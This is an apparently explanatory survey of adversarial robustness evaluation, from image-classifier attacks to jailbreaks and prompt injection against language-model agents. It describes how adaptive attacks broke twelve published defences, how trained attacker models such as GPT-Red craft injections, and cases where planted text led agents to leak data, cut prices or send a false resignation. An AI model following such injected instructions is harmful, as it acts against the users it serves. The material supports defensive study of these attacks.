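Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, without tuning it to any of the models. The measured accuracy was lower than the paper had reported for all but two models, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Fixed settings also make scores comparable across models, so RobustBench could use the scores for a leaderboard.

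The same fixed settings prevent AutoAttack from adapting to a defence it wasn't built for. In the rounding example, its three gradient attacks would fail. A query search would find the bad input, because there are only eight ways to move three coordinates up or down by 0.3, but a photograph has far more combinations and 5,000 queries may not be enough. The four attacks also don't try to evade a separate detector. Adaptation can matter even when a defence's score looks ordinary. The attack adapted to MeanSparse left its accuracy about two points lower than AutoAttack had.

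Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence against a defence, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence for it, especially if the defence alters the image or the gradient in an unusual way.

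### Checks on the tests themselves

An attack can also fail because of faulty software. The AttackBench benchmark (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks and allows each attack the same number of passes through the network. It scores each attack by how close it comes, over the whole range of ε, to the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues say these gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

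The benchmark did not include retests of published defences, so it doesn't show which scores are wrong. But two papers that both used Auto-PGD may have run attacks of very different strength, so a reader needs to know which library each one used.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) retested 30 published models in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They used attacks that look for the smallest change that makes the model mislabel each picture, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. For example, if the smallest changes for four pictures are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 75% at 4/255 and 50% at 8/255. They used 17 of the models to choose the best combination of attacks, then tested it on the other 13.

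At the usual ℓ∞ limits, the new combination was very slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving accuracies 0.2 points higher on average. At the usual ℓ2 limits it was stronger, leaving accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness mainly for models facing a type of change they weren't trained for, so ℓ2 leaderboard scores aren't necessarily 1.5 points too high. None of those 13 models had trained against ℓ2 attacks. Five of the other 17 had, and for these the two methods agree to within 0.1 points.

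The choice of ε affects the rankings more. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places as ε varied. The norm also matters. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes was in the bottom half for the three other norms. A leaderboard position therefore applies only to the norm and ε tested. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that all their attacks use gradients, so their method can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients.

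In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether a smooth rise in loss or a steady gradient direction during an attack shows that a model is robust, as some researchers hope. The test used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and two copies of a small network, one trained against changes of up to 0.1 and the other against changes of up to 0.2. After 20 steps of PGD, their average losses were similar, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't measure robustness, and that the number of steps before the first error separates models better.

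The evidence about loss is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two copies had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3% and would be expected to have similar losses. The result for gradient direction is more convincing. At the first step, the measure of how well successive gradients matched averaged 0.76 for one copy and 0.20 for the other, despite their similar accuracy at that ε. The study doesn't bear directly on published scores, but smooth attack curves are very weak evidence of robustness. The first copy's fall from 73% to 8% when ε doubled is also a good reason to ask for results at more than one value of ε.

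Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide worse cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, proposes a way to look for them. The tester plants probes, called canaries, in the training data. On CIFAR-10, these are 1% of the training pictures, chosen because, according to a reference network, a small change might push them across the boundary to another label. The tester gives each canary that other label. After training, the tester takes the canaries for which the network has learned the wrong label and searches for a small change to each picture that makes the network predict the correct one.

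Against a network trained with Mądry's method, an ordinary attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.8% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly. The search restored the right label on 91.1% of the learned canaries, and for 61.1% it needed no more than 4/255. Three training methods with robust accuracies between 49.8% and 52.7% had recovery rates from 64.3% to 91.1%, so the audit can distinguish models with similar robust accuracy.

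But the two rates measure different things. A canary is a picture that the network has learned to mislabel, so a change that pushes it back towards its true label may be easy to find. In one test, the researchers picked the canaries and their wrong labels at random, and the recovery rate was still 52.3%, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary attack. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from the mislabelling itself and not from finding the network's weakest points.

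The audit doesn't change the published accuracies. Planting the canaries changed robust accuracy by less than two points, and no attack succeeded within a certified radius, although the canaries' radii were much smaller than those of ordinary pictures. The audit requires retraining, so an outsider with only the finished model can't run it.

### A procedure for judging a claim

A reader with access to the model can work through the steps below, and one with only the paper can check its results for the warning signs described in those steps. Steps 3 to 5 include the five signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues list.

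1. Write down the claim: the dataset, the norm, ε, what the attacker knows and the clean accuracy. For a detector, Carlini and Wagner recommend giving the share of attacks it catches when it wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary pictures. It is a bad sign if any of this is missing, or if the "white-box" attack ignored part of the defence.

2. Try the attack software on models with known results. It should reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to about 0% and, if it is as strong as AutoAttack, Mądry's to about 44%. If either keeps much more, the software or its settings are at fault.

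3. Attack the whole defence with one gradient step, then with many, and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Many steps should do far more damage than one. If more attack steps do not help, or one step does better, the search is probably stuck.

4. Raise ε in stages until there is no limit. Accuracy should keep falling and end at zero, since an unlimited attacker can swap the picture for one of something else. If it levels off above zero, the attack has failed. The developers of one of Tramèr's thirteen defences had reported accuracy above zero on MNIST at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square.

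5. Attack without the model's gradients, using random changes, queries and examples from other networks. A white-box attack should do at least as well as any of these. If a black-box attack beats it, or if random changes fool the model on pictures that survived it, the gradients are probably masked.

6. Run AutoAttack and look at its four parts separately. If Square Attack succeeds on many pictures that survived the other three, the gradients are unreliable. If the total is far below the developers' own figure, their attack was weak.

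7. Design an attack for this particular defence, even if no warning sign has appeared. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five signs as proof of honest gradients, although masking doesn't always produce them. Work out which part of the defence does the work, replace any step that spoils the gradient, average over any randomness, and include any detector in the loss. It is a bad sign if robustness depends on a step that should make no difference, or if adding the defence to adversarial training gives a lower score than adversarial training alone.

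8. Combine the attacks picture by picture, counting a picture as a failure if any of them succeeded. Reporting only the most successful single attack overstates robustness. If one attack fools the model on 30 pictures out of 100 and another on 30 different ones, the robust accuracy is at most 40%, not 70%.

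## Hardening language models and agents

A language model reads text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as those for searching the web, reading email or running programs. Most attacks on these systems are jailbreaks or prompt injections.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who looks for a wording that gets the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as help with making a biological weapon. In a typical prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a stranger plants instructions in an email, and when the user asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent follows those instructions, perhaps by sending the stranger private files. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whether the attack defeats the intentions of the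 model designer or those of the user.

Prompt injection can also be direct, with the attacker typing instructions into the chat to override rules set by the company that runs it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common defence against both kinds, called the instruction hierarchy. It ranks sources of text, with the system's own instructions at the top, then the developer's, then the user's, and material from tools at the bottom. The model learns to obey the higher source when two conflict. But it learns this from examples, so an attacker can look for texts that still make it obey the lower source.

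### What happens to the min-max formula

The formula for hardening a classifier was

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a language model, the loss L, the set S and the search for the maximum all cause trouble.

A classifier is wrong when its label differs from y, but a chatbot's reply has no single correct y to compare it with. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition either. Early tests only searched the reply for certain phrases. Most tests now use another language model to judge the reply, and the judge makes mistakes. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge may get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses.

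*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A low score may therefore reflect a design choice rather than vulnerability to attacks.

The loss is clearer for prompt injection. Either the agent sent the email or it didn't, and a program can check.

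In both cases a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, much as the small MNIST networks resisted attack by giving every digit the same label. The defender therefore also has to measure usefulness, and no single test set covers everything people do with a chatbot.

For language models, the set S has no natural limit. A small ε ensures that a picture's original label is still correct, but instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to stay close to any starting input, and S becomes the set of all texts. In an injection, the attacker may control only one email or web page, but can write anything there. Some attackers can even retrain a model whose parameters are public, changing θ, which only the defender controls in the formula.

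Without a limit, it is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

The search is harder because text is discrete. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to adjust those numbers, but the adjusted list usually matches no token. If δ in the earlier one-number example could only be −1, 0 or 1, it could not equal 1/3, where the loss peaks, and following the slope from 0 to 1 would lower the loss.

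Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of that length, so even 256,000 queries cover almost none of them. By comparison, the strongest attack on Mądry's MNIST network took 2,000 gradient calculations per image.

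Gradient attacks need a differentiable loss, so researchers often maximise the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing to the request. This is a poor proxy for harm, because a reply can begin with agreement and contain nothing useful to an attacker. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

Testers of language models also lose a way to check that an attack works, because removing the attack's limits no longer guarantees success. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* notes that unlimited automated attacks on language models often fail, although people working by hand succeed. A failed attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on a classifier.

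### The argument that the field is not progressing

Rando and colleagues conclude that research on attacking and defending language models "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". After ten years, researchers had not solved the problem of small changes to images, even though it had a clear loss, a bounded S and useful gradients, all of which language models lack. Results are also hard to reproduce because companies change their models without notice, and outsiders cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because the model improved or because someone added a filter.

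Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the new problems are harder because they are real, whereas the old ones were toy problems. They don't really rebut this, and Gilmer and colleagues had asked for such a shift to real problems in 2018. Another is that preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying pictures, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to work out when the explanation would be appropriate. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, which makes the prohibition hard to define and even harder to test.

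Companies could also use several layers of filters, some of them secret, to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users but object that it prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. They argue that newer models, which are harder to attack, show progress against average attacks but not against the worst ones.

They advise that a paper should either show a real danger in a real system or study a small, well-defined problem, and should say which it is doing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* suggests some problems of the second kind. A test could check only whether an attack makes the model use a slur, which is far easier to detect than harm in general. Or a researcher could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. The researcher then knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one is measurably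 weak, a check that was lost when S became unlimited.

The same paper admits that work on simple problems can miss real attacks. People have found plain rewordings of harmful requests that got past most leading models and that automated attacks had missed.

The pessimistic argument seems stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. An injection's success can be checked, and the attacker controls a known part of the input, which at least partly closes two of the three gaps in the formula. The third gap is the search for attacks, which much of the recent work tries to replace.

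### Substitutes for the gradient search

A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, which can change smoothly. One approach trains the model against attacks on these numbers. The training program uses the gradient to find a small change that is as damaging as possible, and trains the model to behave well despite it. This makes ε and PGD usable again. But there may be no text that would cause this change, and a real attack may cause a much larger one. Rando and colleagues list this approach among the defences whose security nobody can quantify. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* treats internal attacks mainly as a tool for developers, since outsiders rarely have the access these attacks require.

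A second language model can also act as the attacker. It writes an attack, the target model responds, and a program scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write the kinds of text that scored well. This method requires access to the target's responses but not its gradients.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets the weight

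(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each success gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing, which is a serious problem against a well-defended model.

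In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramer get around this by comparing each attempt with the best one so far, so that a failed attempt that comes closer to succeeding still receives some reward. Their attacker defeated Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was fine-tuned to resist prompt injection and had withstood template-based attacks.

People are the other substitute. They can invent new kinds of attack where a program would only vary old ones, but they are slow and expensive, and they produce too few examples to train a large model.

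### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack they expected to work, adjusted it, and ran it with plenty of computation. The attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

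| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
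| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, uses a secret test task to detect injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured it differently from the others, by how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. Under their attack, accuracy was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

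The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They are also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken. A detector that fails against a determined attacker may still stop careless ones, and the team recommends detectors for that limited purpose.

The human competitors broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, they succeeded in all of them and the automated search succeeded in 69%, so a defence can withstand the algorithm and still be breakable. The human result pools the successes of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the algorithm.

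The failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant to training, because their developers trained the models on attack examples prepared in advance, partly by rules and partly by optimisation. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and face a fixed set of injections. An adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM images, had failed against PGD in much the same way.

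Nasr and colleagues make this comparison too, arguing that adversarial training has made image models meaningfully robust only when attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. That suggests doing the same with language models, but Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences they tested, failed even though its developers had trained its detector in a similar way, with a min-max objective.

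Including an attack in the training loop isn't enough if the attack is weak. For images, Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD finds inputs close to the worst case, but nobody has comparable evidence for text. A language model trained against even a strong attacker may have learned to resist only the inputs that attacker finds.

### Self-play, and a first test of it

In self-play, the attacker and the defender both learn. The attacker gets a reward for breaking the defender, and the defender gets one for resisting attacks while still doing its job. As the defender learns to stop one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another, which the defender then trains against.

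The contest between attacker and defender can cycle. In learning to stop attack A, the defender may forget how to stop attack B, so the attacker returns to B, and later to A, much like the spammer in Dalvi's 2004 paper.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARLAS, a method meant to prevent such cycles. ARLAS keeps a copy of the attacker from every round of training. The agent trains against copies picked at random from all rounds, so that it doesn't forget how to resist old attacks. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so that it has to find new attacks.

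The agent does tasks on simulated web pages, such as booking a flight, and holds invented private details, such as a password. At each step the attacker adds a text to a random line of the page. The rewards come at the end:

| Outcome | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, but both sides lose in the last row. That row is useful because it prevents the agent from winning by doing nothing.

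Small models initially rarely succeed at either role, which leaves reinforcement learning with few successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained both models to imitate successful episodes from larger models. They then ran 15 rounds of self-play, using Gemma3 12B and, separately, Qwen3 14B.

On unseen web tasks, the Gemma agent leaked less than agents trained by the other methods in the comparison, whichever method's attacker it faced. The attacker trained by the same method as the Gemma agent was also the strongest tested, and it was still gaining on the agent. When Wang and colleagues paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, the attack success rate rose from stage to stage.

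The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, which neither model had trained on:

| Agent | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B, original | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma3 12B, ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemma3 12B, ARLAS without old attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemma3 12B, SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, original | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, ARLAS | 1.4% | 31.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training against old attackers is critical, because the Gemma agent trained without them did slightly worse than the original. But SPAG, an earlier self-play method that pairs only the newest attacker and agent, did just as well as ARLAS. On AgentDojo, MetaSecAlign's attack success rate of 2% looked better than ARLAS's 5.4% with Gemma, but the benchmark's standard attacks are fixed, so low rates on it are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

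### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a far larger scale. GPT-Red is an attacker model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and then trained with about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. A round of the game goes like this:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model and a goal for the attack, such as making the agent upload simulated private data.
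2. It picks the text that GPT-Red may change. This is usually a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few ordinary files. Privileged files are off limits.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what happened and revises it. The number of tries is limited.
4. GPT-Red submits a final version. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
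5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

This set-up fills in much of what the min-max formula lacked. S is any valid text in one chosen place, the loss is a check on what the agent did, and the trained attacker does the searching. (GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, for which Wallace and colleagues scored replies against a written list of criteria. That keeps the old difficulty of defining harm, and they say that jailbreaks got less of the training.)

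Testing drafts of an attack on the defender helps the attacker a great deal. In a separate experiment, an attacker with no special training did better by revising one attack over many tries than by making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

Training the attacker against several defenders also matters, because with only one it tended to settle on a narrow style of attack. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to target weaknesses specific to each defender. That is good for training, but if different models have different weaknesses, a different attacker may find some that GPT-Red misses.

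OpenAI tested GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked agents through planted text. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). This weakens the claim by Rando and colleagues that the best attacks come from people, at least for injections with a fixed goal. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

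GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 fared

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had written. Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks, some datasets and one whole domain, agentic coding, out of this training so that they could use them for testing:

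| Test | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest stored attacks, unseen datasets and agentic coding | From just over 50% to 89% |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Over 96% |
| People's attacks from that competition, replayed | 100% |
| A class of direct injection that an early GPT-Red discovered | 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row shows the hardest test, because Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They add that errors in the automatic scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, so its robustness doesn't seem to come from being less capable or less willing to help.

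These are large improvements, but most of the tests use GPT-Red or its earlier versions as the attacker, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for older models, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that a perfect score against old attacks can mean little. None of these tests uses a new attacker from outside OpenAI against GPT-5.6.

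There is a further difference from adversarial training of classifiers, in which the program makes new attacks against the current parameters for every batch. OpenAI generated the attacks for GPT-5.6 after GPT-Red had finished its own training. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have learned from a large and varied collection of stored attacks and not from a live opponent. The attacker catches up between releases instead, since OpenAI trained a stronger one for each successive model. (The paper dates this practice from GPT-5.2, the announcement from GPT-5.3.)

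A smaller experiment gives more direct support for self-play. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against an attacker that kept learning, and compared it with models trained against attackers that did not learn. The model trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections it hadn't trained on. So self-play appears better than training on fixed attacks. It is still unknown whether it would withstand the kind of effort that defeated the twelve earlier defences, and finding out would take an independent team with a comparable budget.

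### Prompt-injection figures in 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The rates depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat gives figures from the February card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the June card for Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 figures come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI.

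| Model | Setting | Attacker and attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
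| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 | Planted in tool results | GPT-Red, average over attempts | Below 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Typed into the chat | GPT-Red, average over attempts | 0.05% |

Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a coding environment but failed more than half the time when it operated a screen and the attacker could keep trying. A company that saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model operate a screen. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points to a similar gap in the August update of the GPT-5.6 card, where attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than those typed into the chat.

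Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.8 has a higher attack success rate in coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because the attack was stronger. The averages for GPT-5.6 give the chance that a single attempt works, so they aren't comparable to a rate after 200 attempts, which gives the chance that at least one works. The rate below 4% is for the model without OpenAI's surrounding safeguards, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

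An outside benchmark avoids some of these problems by giving several companies' models the same test. In its June card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which is closely related to Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

Both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and later review of conversations to catch the requests that the model itself does not refuse.

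## Anticipating attacks while the model is in use

A model would never need an update after release if its developer could solve the min-max problem exactly, with the right perturbation set and a low enough worst-case loss on every input. Language models fall well short of this, and even the best agents fail against a small share of known attacks.

A released model is also a fixed target, so attackers can study it for months, spend more on searching for attacks than the developer did, and reuse successful attacks against many users. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the way a good cipher does.

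### Repeated play

Hardening a model in use is a game with many rounds, which could be days or model updates. In round t, the defender chooses parameters θₜ using whatever the earlier rounds revealed. The attacker sees the result and chooses a change δₜ. The defender wants a low total over all T rounds:

L(θ₁, x₁ + δ₁, y₁) + L(θ₂, x₂ + δ₂, y₂) + … + L(θ_T, x_T + δ_T, y_T)

L now stands for all the harm done in a round, including the harm from refusing useful work. By this measure, a model with a serious weakness that lasts a day can be better than one with a mild weakness that lasts a year.

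Game theorists often judge the defender by regret, which is the total loss minus what the best fixed choice would have lost against the same attacks. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors each day and always picks the one that burglars have tried more often, or the left one if the counts are equal. Burglars who know this can alternate between the doors, starting with the right, and get in every time. After 100 days the guard has failed 100 times. A guard who stayed at either door would have failed 50 times, so the regret is 50, and it grows by one every two days. Choosing a door by coin toss each morning would limit the expected failures to 50, because the burglars can't predict the coin.

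*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives a more elaborate example, in which the defender always plays the best strategy against the average of past attacks. An attacker who repeats a six-round cycle makes the defender's regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A model has an advantage over this defender, because training it against a new attack need not undo its protection against an old one. But if each patch weakens an earlier one, a developer who patches only last month's attacks has much the same problem as the defender.

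Some training methods run several rounds of attack and defence before the model is released. *CoDeL* (2026) alternates between searching for injections that still fool the agent and training the agent on them. The search program keeps a record of what has worked on each task, so it doesn't start afresh whenever the agent changes. *CoER* (2026) lets the attacker plant several texts during one task and write the later ones in response to what the agent has already done.

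How the defender is scored matters as much as the order of moves. In *CoER*, the defender aims to finish the task without being compromised. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a jailbreak as a conversation and gives the defender −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the best possible score.

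### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
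| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding at least once. That helps a lot if each attempt costs money or risks a ban, and much less if a program can keep trying for free.

Real attempts are not independent. At the 17.8% success rate that VentureBeat gives for a first attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen without safeguards, eight independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. It took 200 attempts to reach about that rate, probably because attacks succeed almost at once in some scenarios and keep failing in others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack always works on one task in 100 and never on the other 99, and then 100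 attempts on a randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance of success, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. But an attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than 63%, so that figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

If agents read a million pages with planted instructions and follow them 0.1% of the time, attackers can expect 1,000 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

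Attack success rates near zero also need careful interpretation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is one independent test, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is a clear improvement, but attackers outside the benchmark can make more than 15 attempts.

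### OpenAI's update cycle for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types in the browser as the user would, so an attacker could plant instructions in any page, email or shared document it opens. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle for finding and fixing weaknesses:

1. An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning as GPT-Red later was, drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft several times before submitting a final version.
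2. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
3. Engineers study the records for weaknesses outside the model, and change the monitoring, the safety instructions that the agent receives or other safeguards.
4. OpenAI releases the update and starts again. It also watches for attacks by outsiders and feeds their techniques into the search.

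The first step works on the inner problem and the second on the outer one. The third changes parts of the system that the formula leaves out.

OpenAI's main advantage over outsiders is that its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI reports that the Atlas attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

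In response to a newly discovered class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new agent, which it released to all Atlas users in December 2025 along with stronger safeguards. The announcement is good evidence that the cycle finds attacks that people had missed, but it gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much harder the new agent is to attack.

OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end. It compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and expects to work on it for years. It says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

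### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof supporting continual monitoring and updating. Its author, Apostol Vassilev, also led the work on NIST's taxonomy of attacks. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) presents the result and appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. A preprint from December 2025 contains the full argument. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust".

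The proof starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts, and there are infinitely many forbidden ones because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. According to the theorem, for every checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it receives.

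This argument applies Gödel's reasoning to prompts. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which is built on statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

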